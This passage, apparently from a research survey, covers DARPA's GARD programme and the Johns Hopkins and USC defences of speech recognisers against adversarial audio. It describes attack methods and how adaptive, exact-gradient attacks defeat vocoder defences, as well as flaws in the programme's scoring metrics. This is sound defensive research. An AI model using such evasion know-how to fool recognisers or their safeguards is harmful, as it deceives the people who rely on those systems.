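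Defences had received even less attention. *Hidden Voice Commands* includes a detector that identified the paper's own attacks with 99.8% accuracy. In what they call preliminary experiments, Yuan and colleagues tried two defences that disturb the incoming audio. Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence against adversarial examples that had been tested on anything but images. They also left open whether one perturbation could work on many recordings, and whether an attack built on one speech recogniser would work on another.

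## What the GARD programme asked for and how it ran

### DARPA's earlier speech programmes

DARPA funded speech recognition research for decades before it funded work on defending recognisers against attack. It ran a programme on speech understanding until the mid-1970s, then stopped funding such work for about ten years. American funders had turned against language technology after a committee led by John R. Pierce published a critical report in 1966. When DARPA resumed funding around 1986, its managers needed a way to show that the money was producing results.

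Charles Wayne, who joined DARPA in 1988 and managed its speech programme, developed what researchers now call the common task method. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes it as an open competition with shared training data and a numerical score. DARPA set the targets, the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the official tests, and the teams met every year to compare results. By 1989, an early version of Sphinx, the speech recogniser that Carlini and colleagues later attacked, had reached 94% accuracy on a thousand-word vocabulary without training on the individual speaker.

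A competition like this needs a lot of transcribed speech. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that a shortage of shareable data was holding research back. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992 with a DARPA grant, collects recordings and texts and distributes them from the University of Pennsylvania. When it was founded, even the largest companies could not easily afford all the data they needed, and small firms and universities risked being shut out of the work.

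Wayne worked at DARPA again from 2001 to 2005 and ran EARS, which aimed to lower error rates on natural conversation in English, Chinese and Arabic. In 2005 the agency began GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation). Teams led by IBM, BBN and SRI worked on recognising Mandarin and Arabic speech, translating it into English and extracting information from it.

Liberman and Wayne later wrote a history of these programmes. Interactive AI Magazine's summary of that history credits the results to the common task method, clear numerical targets and strong funding over several years. This is an insider's account, because Wayne was describing his own work. GARD used much the same approach, with numerical targets, regular evaluations and shared test software.

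One part of the recipe, the shared test set, does not suit adversarial audio. In an ordinary speech competition, every system transcribes the same recordings, so error rates from different years are comparable. But an attacker makes new recordings for each system. If a competition reused files perturbed to fool last year's recogniser, a new defence could score well only because no attack had been designed for it.

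### A call for general defences

DARPA announced GARD in a notice on 24 January 2019. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted the agency as saying that "the field now appears increasingly pessimistic" and describing an arms race in which new attacks appeared as soon as there were defences against the old ones.

DARPA announced the launch of GARD on 6 February 2019 in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Hava Siegelmann, the programme's first manager, justified the work by saying that people had rushed to use machine learning while paying little attention to its weaknesses. DARPA's example was a self-driving car that read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Siegelmann wanted systems that were "incapable of being deceived" and suggested the immune system as a model, because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

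DARPA published its formal call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, on 12 February 2019. The agency wanted a theory of what makes a system defensible, general defence algorithms, and a way of testing defences in realistic scenarios. It refused to fund research that dealt only with particular attacks.

DARPA explained the last condition by discussing adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs. It called the method promising because it protects against any attack within the chosen size limit, however the perturbation was calculated. But adversarial training was slow, and the protection applied only to the measure of size used in training, so an attacker who used a different measure could still get through. This is a serious limitation for audio, because an attacker can use psychoacoustic masking instead of keeping to the usual size limits,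 as Qin and colleagues showed soon after the call came out.

Teams could apply to develop defences (including the theory behind them) or to build the testbed, but no organisation could win both kinds of contract, because DARPA didn't want anyone evaluating their own work. DARPA planned several awards for defences and one for the testbed. A separate government evaluator would design the scenarios and run the tests. The teams would meet the evaluators twice a year, with the main evaluation near the end of each phase.

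The programme was to last 48 months in three phases, and DARPA told applicants to assume a start on 1 December 2019.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Input | One camera or one audio source | Several cameras or audio sources | Different senses together, such as audio and video |
| New powers for the attacker | None listed | Black-box access, more resources, combined attacks | White-box access, more resources |
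| Audio tasks | Sound classification; speaker identification | Sound prediction and limited-dictionary speech to text added | As in Phase 2 |

The programme's attacks became harder to defend against as it went on. The speech literature had developed in roughly the reverse order. Most of its strong results by 2019 came from attackers who had the full model, because that is the easiest position to attack from. A team that followed DARPA's timetable might not face such an attacker in an official evaluation until the last 18 months. However, the call allowed evaluators to mix different levels of attacker knowledge in any phase, so they could have introduced one earlier.

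### Where speech recognition came in

Every defence team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both, so a team could complete the programme without working on audio. DARPA noted that there was far less research on attacking audio than on attacking images.

Those who chose audio started with two tasks that each produce a single label. Sound classification identifies the type of sound in a recording. Speaker identification determines who is talking, and GARD's first test of it was to use 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. GARD added speech recognition only in Phase 2, more than a year after the programme started, as "limited-dictionary speech to text".

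DARPA did not define that phrase in the call. It presumably meant a recogniser that chooses from a small, fixed vocabulary, such as a list of spoken commands. If each recording contains one command, the task is almost the same as classification. The system picks one answer from a list, and a defence can protect that choice as it would protect the label on a photograph. A recogniser that writes whole sentences has far more possible outputs, and in a sequence-to-sequence recogniser, one mistake can affect everything it writes afterwards.

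So the call did not ask anyone to defend the kind of recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked in 2019, which handled full sentences and an open vocabulary. A team could have met every requirement for audio with much simpler systems. But the call set only minimum tasks and encouraged teams to propose more, and some GARD teams did defend recognisers of this kind.

DARPA also excluded several neighbouring problems:

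- Robustness to ordinary noise. An attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance, so coping with typical noise is not enough.
- Attacks on military systems, and work on military datasets. DARPA called GARD basic research.
- Theft of data or of private information from a model.
- General cybersecurity, except for weaknesses that the machine-learning model itself introduces.
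- Methods that only detect an attack. Detection could be part of a defence but could not be the whole of it.

Excluding general cybersecurity probably left out the ultrasound attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which exploit the microphone while the recogniser works as designed. Excluding pure detection would have ruled out the most successful defences tested in *Hidden Voice Commands* and *DolphinAttack*, since both were detectors.

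Excluding noise robustness makes sense for a programme about deliberate attacks, but the division is awkward for speech. A recogniser's usefulness in a real room depends largely on how well it copes with noise and echo, so a defence that takes away this ability is a poor trade-off. The teams were free to measure that loss, but DARPA wasn't funding them to do it.

### Published attacks only

GARD relied only on published attacks. DARPA ruled that developing new ones to advance the teams' research was out of scope. If the literature contained too few attacks for a project, the government would renegotiate its terms. The team that built the testbed had to implement the published attacks, add new ones as they appeared during the programme, and adapt them to the scenarios.

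This rule made practical sense because it kept military funding on defences against attacks and gave the teams a common set of attacks to measure themselves against. It also meant that a US defence agency was not paying dozens of researchers to invent ways of breaking commercial products, though DARPA did not give this as a reason.

The rule conflicts with the use of adaptive attacks, because a published attack cannot have been designed for a new defence. In practice, adapting an old attack is hard to distinguish from inventing a new one. Running projected gradient descent through an extra cleaning step is a routine change to a published method, but some defences require larger changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had shown in 2018 that an attacker may need a different way of computing gradients when a defence hides or scrambles them.

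The defenders also knew in advance what they would be tested on. DARPA planned to set the list of attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation, and it promised the teams ample notice of the scenarios. A real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack. Whether GARD's evaluations corrected for this difference depended on how far the testbed team and the government evaluator adapted the attacks to each defence, which the call left to them.

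### The claim about physical audio attacks

DARPA wrote in the call that "at present, no physical audio attacks or defenses exist in the literature." This was wrong, because researchers had already published both. The call defined a physical attack as one that alters the environment, as a sticker on a street sign does, and a digital attack as one that alters data already in the system. Playing a crafted sound from a loudspeaker is plainly a physical attack under that definition. Carlini and colleagues had done this with mangled commands in 2016, and their paper, *Hidden Voice Commands*, also tested defences. In 2018, Yuan and colleagues did it with songs, and Yakura and Sakuma with short phrases.

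DARPA's claim would be easier to defend if it were narrower. Nobody had yet added a perturbation too faint to notice to an ordinary recording of speech, played it over a real loudspeaker, and made a recogniser transcribe a full sentence of the attacker's choice. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed when played aloud, and Qin and colleagues had not yet published their work with simulated rooms. DARPA may also have been thinking of its own starting tasks, sound classification and speaker identification, which these papers on spoken commands barely cover, but it wrote neither limit into the claim.

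The mistake could have mattered because DARPA wanted at least one physical-world evaluation in every phase and allowed only published attacks. Anyone who believed its statement would have had no attack to play through a loudspeaker in an audio test, and good reason to run the physical evaluation on images.

### Two scores for a defence

DARPA measured a defence by how much of the accuracy lost to an attack it recovered. The calculation uses four numbers:

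- $N$, the system's accuracy with no attack and no defence
- $P$, its accuracy under attack with no defence
- $M$, its accuracy under attack with the new defence
- $B$, its accuracy under attack with an existing, baseline defence

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) divides the accuracy that the new defence recovers by the accuracy that the attack destroyed:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M - P}{N - P}$$

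A score of 0 means the defence had no effect, a score of 1 means it restored the original accuracy, and a negative score means it made things worse.

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence with the old one:

$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M - P}{B - P}$$

A score above 1 means that the new defence recovers more than the baseline. DARPA suggested adversarial training as the baseline.

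Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, an attack cuts this to 10%, adversarial training raises it to 30%, and a new defence raises it to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 percentage points lost, so its DFOM is 60/80, or 0.75. Adversarial training recovers 20 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 60/20, or 3.

DARPA set these goals, with DFOM before the stroke and DIBD after it:

| Input | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
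|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The goals start out the same for all three. By the end, a sound defence was supposed to be a hundred times better than the baseline, while an image defence had to be only three times better. This looks like a much more ambitious goal for sound, but the arithmetic makes it a strange one. Dividing one score by the other gives

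$$\frac{\mathrm{DFOM}}{\mathrm{DIBD}} = \frac{B - P}{N - P}$$

which is the share of the lost accuracy that the baseline recovers by itself. DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defended system does better under attack than the original did without one. For DIBD to exceed 100, then, the baseline has to recover less than 1% of what the attack destroyed. In the example above, adversarial training would have to leave the classifier below 10.8% accuracy. Since it reached 30%, even a perfect defence would score only 80/20, or 4, and would miss the Phase 3 goal for sound by a wide margin.

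The goal therefore made sense only if DARPA expected adversarial training to be almost useless for sound and video. DARPA gave no reason for the figure. It also described the goals as using "the DFOM or DIBD metrics", so it may have meant that a team could meet either one. In that case, a sound team could ignore the factor of 100 and aim to recover 95% of the loss, which would still be an extremely good result.

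DIBD is also unstable when the baseline is poor. If $B$ is close to $P$, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes very large. Suppose the baseline raises the same classifier's accuracy only from 10% to 10.5%. A defence that raises it to 60% then has a DIBD of 100, although the classifier still gets four answers in ten wrong. The defence's DFOM of 0.63 is more informative here.

The goals applied to the 90th percentile of scores over random samples of inputs, which is also ambiguous. DARPA probably meant that nine in ten samples should reach the target, but a 90th percentile above the target literally means only that at least one in ten does.

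### What the scores leave out

Neither formula includes the defended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, and $N$ comes from the undefended system. The formulas therefore would not directly penalise a defence that made a recogniser noticeably worse in everyday use. DARPA also planned to look at false alarms from attack detectors, computing time, energy use and other measures, but set no numerical goals for them. It wrote that a defence might beat its target and still be too resource-intensive to use.

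The scores also depend heavily on the attack used to measure $M$. DARPA recognised part of this problem, warning that people could game one of its auxiliary measures, the gap $N - M$, by pairing a weak defence with a weak attack. It called that gap "net defense effectiveness", a confusing name because a better defence makes the gap smaller. DFOM can be gamed in a related way. An attack that is strong against the undefended system but doesn't account for the defence gives a low $P$, a high $M$ and a score that looks excellent. Żelasko and colleagues tested a vocoder defence against both kinds of attacker. If accuracy is 100 minus the word error rate (WER), $M$ would be 67.9 for an attacker who ignored the vocoder and 23.3 for one who took it into account.

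Transcripts raise a further difficulty, because the formulas assume an accuracy between 0% and 100%. WER can exceed 100%, so an accuracy calculated from it can fall below zero. Imagine a recogniser with a WER of 5% on clean speech and an attack that makes it babble until its WER reaches 400%. (The highest rate that Żelasko and colleagues reported was higher still.) In the formula, $N$ is 95 and $P$ is −300. Now add a "defence" that deletes the whole transcript. That brings WER down to 100%, so $M$ is 0 and

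$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0 - (-300)}{95 - (-300)} = 0.76$$

This meets the Phase 2 goal without transcribing a word. Capping WER at 100% prevents this, because $M$ and $P$ are then both zero, which makes the score zero. DARPA wrote its definitions for tasks with a single right answer and did not specify a cap. A score for speech would also have to cover both ground-truth WER and target WER.

### Who took part

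Early press reports overstated Intel's role in the programme. In April 2020, Intel (2020) announced that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead a GARD "program team", with Intel as the prime contractor in a four-year, multimillion-dollar joint effort. The subheading on Intel's website left out the word "team", which made it sound as if the two were running all of GARD. Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine-learning spoofing* reported that they would manage the programme, but an update the next day noted that DARPA was still in charge.

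Intel's team set out to improve object detection in images and video by checking whether what the system detects is consistent across space and time and makes sense as a scene. It did not work on speech, at least at first.

Biometric Update, citing the technology publication Protocol, also reported that 15 other organisations would take part, including IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. Several had long experience with speech. IBM and SRI had led teams in GALE, and Carnegie Mellon had built Sphinx. DARPA's official programme page, *GARD*, credits five organisations with the shared tools: Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

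Siegelmann, who had announced the programme, left DARPA unexpectedly, and Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before work began. In the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said the programme had about 15 partners, with universities doing most of the work on defence algorithms and companies doing most of the testing.

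Draper also explained why this research needed public money. He thought Silicon Valley had done little on defences because most commercial AI was not yet critical to anyone's safety. A bad film recommendation does little harm compared with an attack that disables a car's brakes. He expected more safety-critical uses and wanted defences in place before large-scale attacks began. Like Siegelmann, he drew his main example from driving, and he did not mention wrong transcripts, which are a less obvious danger.

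### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The programme's most tangible result was software for testing defences. DARPA announced on 21 December 2021 that anyone could use it (DARPA, 2021). The main component, Armory, is a testbed that runs a defended model against known attacks in a chosen scenario. Researchers can change the scenario and rerun the evaluation, which helps to show whether a good result holds when the attack changes slightly.

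Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that covers four threats to machine-learning systems. *Evasion* alters an input to fool a finished model, as adversarial audio does. *Poisoning* corrupts the training data. *Extraction* copies a model by querying it, and *inference* works out private facts about the model's training data. GARD dealt only with evasion and poisoning.

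ART began outside GARD, as a way for academics to share code. DARPA funded its further development, including new datasets and evaluation methods. IBM, which had part of its team in Ireland, was one of the main developers. According to Draper's interview with the Open Source Initiative, ART was for developers building a system, while Armory was for the separate groups that test a system before an organisation buys or uses it.

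They came with APRICOT, a set of images for testing defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that confuse object detectors. Google Research also supplied a collection of defences that it knew to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding the faults. Draper said the aim was to teach people how to avoid common mistakes in evaluation. This practice is sensible because many defences in the field looked good until someone else attacked them, and it partly makes up for GARD's rule against inventing attacks.

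DARPA did not mention speech in the 2021 announcement, and the new dataset it described was for images. The omission is better evidence of what the agency chose to publicise than of what the software could do, since the 2019 call had required a testbed that handled audio as well as images and video. A shared library helps speech researchers compare defences, because an attack such as Carlini and Wagner's involves a long optimisation, a particular recogniser and many settings. Two teams that write their own versions may get different results for reasons unrelated to their defences.

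Shared code makes it easy to run known attacks the same way every time, but it can't settle whether a defence is secure, because an adaptive attack still takes someone who understands that defence and wants to break it. Like DARPA's older speech programmes, Armory supplied common test conditions, but it could not supply a final, fixed test.

### Money and the end of the programme

DARPA did not set the size of individual awards in its 2019 call, and Intel described its contract only as "multimillion-dollar". DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), citing budget documents, reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the work was ending. The $10 million was a request for the programme's last year, so multiplying it by the programme's length would not give a reliable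 total. It also covered all of GARD, in which speech was optional. DARPA says it has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through its broader AI Next campaign, which makes GARD a fairly small programme by the agency's standards.

GARD was originally due to finish at the end of November 2023 but ran somewhat later. Draper expected DARPA's funding to stop in 2024, and the budget documents showed the programme winding down in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD, said the agency had already given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office, formed in 2022, helps the whole Defense Department adopt AI and can customise the tools for military use. GARD had kept military datasets out of its own research, so it left this adaptation to its successors.

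The civilian versions went to the people who had been building them. Draper expected IBM to continue developing ART and Two Six Technologies to continue developing Armory, and he hoped an international community of volunteers would form around both. DARPA usually funds a field for a few years, then leaves others to continue the work. Draper was about to return to his university under a DARPA rule that limits programme managers to five years.

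Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. His examples were visual, such as a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop reports no DFOM or DIBD scores to show how close any defence came to recovering 95% of lost accuracy, and a state-of-the-art defence could still fall far short of that.

Draper was more cautious. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not believe any single defence would be perfect forever, and that he expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. He thought the best developers could do was share a toolkit, so that a new defence would reach everyone quickly. He also conceded that theory lagged behind practice, although a theoretical foundation had been the first of DARPA's three objectives. Cryptographers can say roughly how much security a longer key adds,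 but Draper said that people who defend AI systems had no equivalent, and that there was "still a long way to go".

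## The defences built by GARD's speech teams

Three GARD-funded studies from Johns Hopkins University took up DARPA's audio tasks in the planned order, first identifying speakers and then transcribing speech.

### Identifying forty speakers

In January 2021, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues published a study of defences for a system that identifies who is speaking. Their test came from a GARD evaluation and used 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, 20 men and 20 women. The system learned each voice from about four minutes of speech and, without an attack, correctly named the speaker in all 1,283 test recordings.

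The attacker in this study had the system's weights, which DARPA's timetable did not allow until the last 18 months. Single-step FGSM with a max-norm of 0.01 did little damage, leaving accuracy at 92.3%, but PGD with the same max-norm reduced it to zero.

Adversarial training, DARPA's suggested baseline, was a poor defence. Training on perturbations of up to 0.01 raised accuracy under PGD to 39.4% but lowered accuracy on clean speech to 75.5%. Five months earlier, *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (Jati and Hsu, 2020), from the University of Southern California (USC), had reported that adversarial training was the best of the defences it compared. The two results are compatible, because the USC tests used fainter attacks. When the Hopkins group trained on perturbations of 0.001, the system kept 97.2% accuracy on clean speech and 90.3% under attacks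 of that size, but only 19.8% under attacks ten times larger.

### How a vocoder removes a perturbation

The group's main alternative was to rebuild the sound before the system heard it. They used Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder that generates a waveform from a spectrogram, in three steps:

1. Compute the spectrogram of the incoming audio. This keeps the energy in each frequency band and discards the exact shape of the waveform.
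2. Give the spectrogram to the vocoder's generator, along with a list of random numbers as long as the recording.
3. Pass the generator's new waveform to the speech system and throw the original away.

In symbols, the system receives

$$\hat{x} = G\big(m(x+\delta),\, z\big)$$

where $m$ computes the spectrogram, $z$ is the list of random numbers and $G$ is the generator. The perturbation $\delta$ can reach the system only by changing the spectrogram, so any part of it that leaves the band energies alone disappears in the first step.

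The generator may remove some of the rest. It learned to produce waveforms that a second network could not tell from real speech, and whose spectrograms matched those of the originals. Its training data contained only ordinary speech, so the hope is that it will turn a slightly odd spectrogram into the nearest ordinary speech. The defender needs no examples of attacks and can leave the speech system's weights unchanged.

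The weak point is that every step is differentiable, so an attacker who has a copy of the vocoder can compute gradients through it. Joshi and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the attacker ran the real vocoder but used an approximation of its gradient. In the other, the attacker computed the gradient exactly. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a max-norm of 0.01. (The vocoder rows have a range for clean speech because the two sets of runs differed slightly.)

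| Defence | Clean speech | Attack with approximate gradients | Attack with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | not applicable | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.5% | not applicable | 39.4% |
| Added noise | 98.0% | not applicable | 97.7% |
| Vocoder | 97.0% to 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Added noise, then vocoder | 95.6% to 95.8% | 96.9% | 86.7% |

The vocoder seemed an almost perfect defence against an attack that used approximate gradients, and running that attack for 50 or 100 steps made little difference. But an attack that used exact gradients defeated it completely. Adding noise was far simpler and worked much better, and putting the vocoder after the noise weakened the defence.

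This is hard to reconcile with the paper's main recommendation to combine noise and the vocoder. The abstract gives the combination an average accuracy of 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system, but the 93% is for attacks that use approximate gradients. Averaging the paper's figures for the same twelve attacks with exact gradients gives about 76% for both the combination and noise alone, so the vocoder helps only when the attacker doesn't have it.

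To withstand PGD, the noise needed a standard deviation roughly ten times the attack's max-norm. Noise this loud did little harm when the system only had to choose among 40 known voices, but it did great harm to speaker verification, where the system must decide whether a speaker is who they claim to be. Verification is usually scored by equal error rate, the error rate at which false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, and 50% is no better than guessing. The undefended system scored 2.2% on clean speech. Adding noise and the vocoder raised this to 21.3%, and PGD at a max-norm of 0.01 still pushed it to 49.5%.

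### From speakers to sentences

Two months later, much the same group published the first of its two GARD studies on speech recognition. Żelasko and colleagues compared DeepSpeech 2, a CTC recogniser that outputs letters, with a sequence-to-sequence recogniser built in the Espresso toolkit. They trained both on the full 960 hours of LibriSpeech, but attacked only the first 100 recordings of its clean test set because attacks are slow to compute.

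They used FGSM, seven-step PGD, and the masked attack of Qin and colleagues. All three aimed at a chosen sentence, but FGSM and the short PGD almost never produced it, so the team treated them as attempts to spoil the transcript. The masked attack did produce the chosen sentences, but it needed a much larger size limit on Espresso (starting at 0.75) than on DeepSpeech 2 (starting at 0.01). The paper has no listening test, so it doesn't show that these versions are "imperceptible", as Qin and colleagues called the original attack.

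Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate (WER) on clean speech from 10.9% to 20.9%, and Espresso's from 4.4% to 11.9%. The team recovered most of this loss by also training the recognisers on noisy speech. Noise of 0.1 raised both systems' error rates to at least 70%. The speaker-recognition system had tolerated noise of 0.2, the level that protected it. A speech recogniser has to distinguish many short sounds in every recording, and noise loud enough to mask the attack also masks those sounds.

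The vocoder did better, as the results for the masked attack show. Except in the row marked otherwise, the attacker ignored the vocoder.

| Recogniser and defence | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER under attack | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise in training and use | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
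| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder and noise in training | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacker knows the vocoder | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Espresso, none | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, noise in training and use | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |
| Espresso, vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Espresso, vocoder and noise in training | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

The last row shows the study's best result. With the defence, Espresso went from transcribing the attacker's sentence to getting about five in six of the spoken words right, and its accuracy on clean speech fell by less than one percentage point. But this version was never tested against an attacker who knew about the vocoder. The team left that experiment out because Espresso is much larger than DeepSpeech 2 and the test would have needed too much computing.

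Żelasko and colleagues did run the adaptive attack on DeepSpeech 2, where it failed to produce the target sentence but made the transcript useless. They count this as a partial defence, which is fair if the danger is a forged command, but it doesn't help someone who relies on captions. The attack was also short, with at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second, compared with 1,000 and 4,000 in Qin and colleagues' original. A longer attack might have produced the target sentence.

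### Label smoothing and borrowed attacks

Espresso's apparent resistance to PGD came at least partly from label smoothing, which trains a model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the correct one.

When the researchers retrained Espresso without label smoothing, its WER under PGD at 0.01 rose from 22.6% to 58.6%, while its WER under FGSM fell from 65.3% to 22.2%. Label smoothing probably changed the gradients in a way that hindered PGD's seven small steps and happened to help FGSM's one large step. If it had simply made the model more robust, removing it would probably have raised the WER under both attacks, which were the same size. The masked attack defeated both versions, with a target WER of 4.0% with label smoothing and 5.8% without, though its size limit was much looser.

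The team also tested attacks built on each recogniser against the other. PGD perturbations of 0.001 built on Espresso raised DeepSpeech 2's WER from 10.9% to only 13.7%, while those built on DeepSpeech 2 itself raised it to 46.4%. Perturbations built on DeepSpeech 2 raised Espresso's WER to 8.0%, slightly more than the 7.9% from those built on Espresso itself. An attacker with the model's weights ought to do better than one without them, so the seven-step attack on Espresso was probably weak.

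No attack built on either Espresso or DeepSpeech 2 made the other system output the attacker's chosen sentence. Masked attacks built on Espresso still gave DeepSpeech 2 a word error rate of 81.2%, which the researchers suggest was because the perturbations were large. The attacks built on DeepSpeech 2 gave Espresso a word error rate of only 17.9%.

### The vocoder on GARD's own scale

GARD's Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers. Żelasko and colleagues do not report it, but their results allow a rough calculation if accuracy is 100 minus WER. Under PGD at 0.01, DeepSpeech 2's accuracy falls from 89.1 to 2.5. With the vocoder and noisy training it is 67.9 if the attacker ignores the vocoder, and 23.3 if the attacker knows about it:

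$$\frac{67.9 - 2.5}{89.1 - 2.5} = 0.76 \qquad\qquad \frac{23.3 - 2.5}{89.1 - 2.5} = 0.24$$

The first score would pass DARPA's Phase 2 goal for sound of 0.7, while the second would miss even the Phase 1 goal of 0.3. The comparison is only illustrative, because DARPA set its goals on a percentile of scores over samples of inputs, and these scores are averages over 100 recordings.

The same calculation works for the other attacks on DeepSpeech 2. For the masked attack, the scores below cap WER at 100%.

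| Attack | WER, no defence | WER and DFOM, attacker ignores vocoder | WER and DFOM, attacker knows vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.0001 | 15.2% | 30.4%, −3.5 | 32.9%, −4.1 |
| PGD, 0.001 | 46.4% | 31.4%, 0.42 | 44.2%, 0.06 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 97.5% | 32.1%, 0.76 | 76.7%, 0.24 |
| Masked attack | 102.4% | 37.2%, 0.70 | 97.6%, 0.03 |

Against the faintest attack, the defended system made twice as many errors as the undefended one. The scores look so extreme because the attack lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, which makes the denominator small. The researchers suspected that DeepSpeech 2 could not handle the vocoder's own distortions, so they retrained it on speech that had gone through the vocoder. Its WER dropped to 13.1% under the faintest attack but stayed about the same, at 31.4%, under PGD at 0.01. The researchers did not test the retrained version against an attacker who knew about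 the vocoder.

### Training a denoiser against its attacker

The third Hopkins study, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022), used adaptive attacks throughout. The team defended a recogniser that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, as Kaldi does. They again used 100 LibriSpeech recordings, and ran PGD for 500 steps as well as seven. They did the work with money from GARD and another DARPA programme, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions.

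They started with a denoiser, a network meant to turn perturbed audio back into the clean original. They computed a large collection of attacks on LibriSpeech's training recordings in advance and trained the denoiser on pairs of attacked and clean recordings. This training covered only those fixed attacks, while a real attacker can compute new ones against the denoiser and the recogniser together.

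So the team put that attacker into the training. For each batch of speech, they ran seven steps of PGD through the whole chain, then adjusted the weights to lower the recogniser's loss on the result. With $g$ for the denoiser, $\phi$ for its weights, $f$ for the recogniser and $\theta$ for its weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

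The team applied adversarial training to the denoiser and recogniser together. In one version they updated both networks. In another they updated only the denoiser and kept the recogniser's parameters $\theta$ fixed, because they feared that the recogniser would become too specialised in perturbed speech. The results below are for a max-norm of 0.01, and every defended system also used a little random noise.

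| Defence | Clean WER | WER, 7 steps | WER, 500 steps | Target WER, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Denoiser trained on fixed attacks | 4.6% | 40.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Recogniser trained on new attacks | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Both trained together | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Denoiser trained through a frozen recogniser | 5.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

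The denoiser trained on fixed attacks gave almost no protection against a 500-step attack. Training it through the frozen recogniser cut the error rate under attack by almost three quarters, but added about one wrong word in a hundred on clean speech. By the same rough calculation as before, its DFOM is 0.78, compared with 0.04 for the original denoiser. This result is the strongest evidence from Hopkins that a defence can protect a transcript from an attacker who knows about it.

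After seven attack steps, the two jointly trained systems have similar error rates, 12.2% and 10.3%, but after 500 steps one has two and a half times the error rate of the other. The seven-step results alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the difference between them. Żelasko and colleagues had used only seven steps in their PGD attack on the vocoder, so it may give less protection than its DFOM of 0.24 suggests.

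The study also gives a real example of the problem with DARPA's other score, which divides a defence's gain by the gain from adversarial training. Adversarially training the recogniser alone recovered 29 of the 93 points lost to the attack. The best defence recovered 72, so its score is about 2.5. Even a perfect defence would have scored only 3.2, below DARPA's Phase 2 goal of 10 for sound.

The protection was limited to fairly faint attacks. The fixed attacks used to train the denoiser included some with a max-norm of 0.1, but the new ones computed during the later training went up to only 0.02. At 0.1, which the researchers call very perceptible, the best system had a WER of 82.8%. It is also unclear from the study how the method would work on a recogniser that writes one token at a time, because the one tested labels frames and then searches for the best sentence.

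### Noise in the spectrogram

*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues at USC, 2022) combined adding noise with rebuilding the audio. Its defence, mel-domain noise flooding, adds random noise to the spectrogram instead of the waveform, then uses a vocoder to turn the noisy spectrogram into sound. The name comes from *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam and Kalita, 2018), which used noise to detect attacks on a system that recognises single commands.

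The USC team ran their tests on DeepSpeech 2 in Armory, the GARD testbed. Armory was open to everyone and the 2022 paper lists no funder, so using the testbed does not make the work a GARD project.

They tried two vocoders, MelGAN and the Parallel WaveGAN that Hopkins had used, and retrained DeepSpeech 2 on the output of each. All the attacks below use untargeted PGD with up to 100 steps. The Parallel WaveGAN rows come from 100 recordings and the others from 500.

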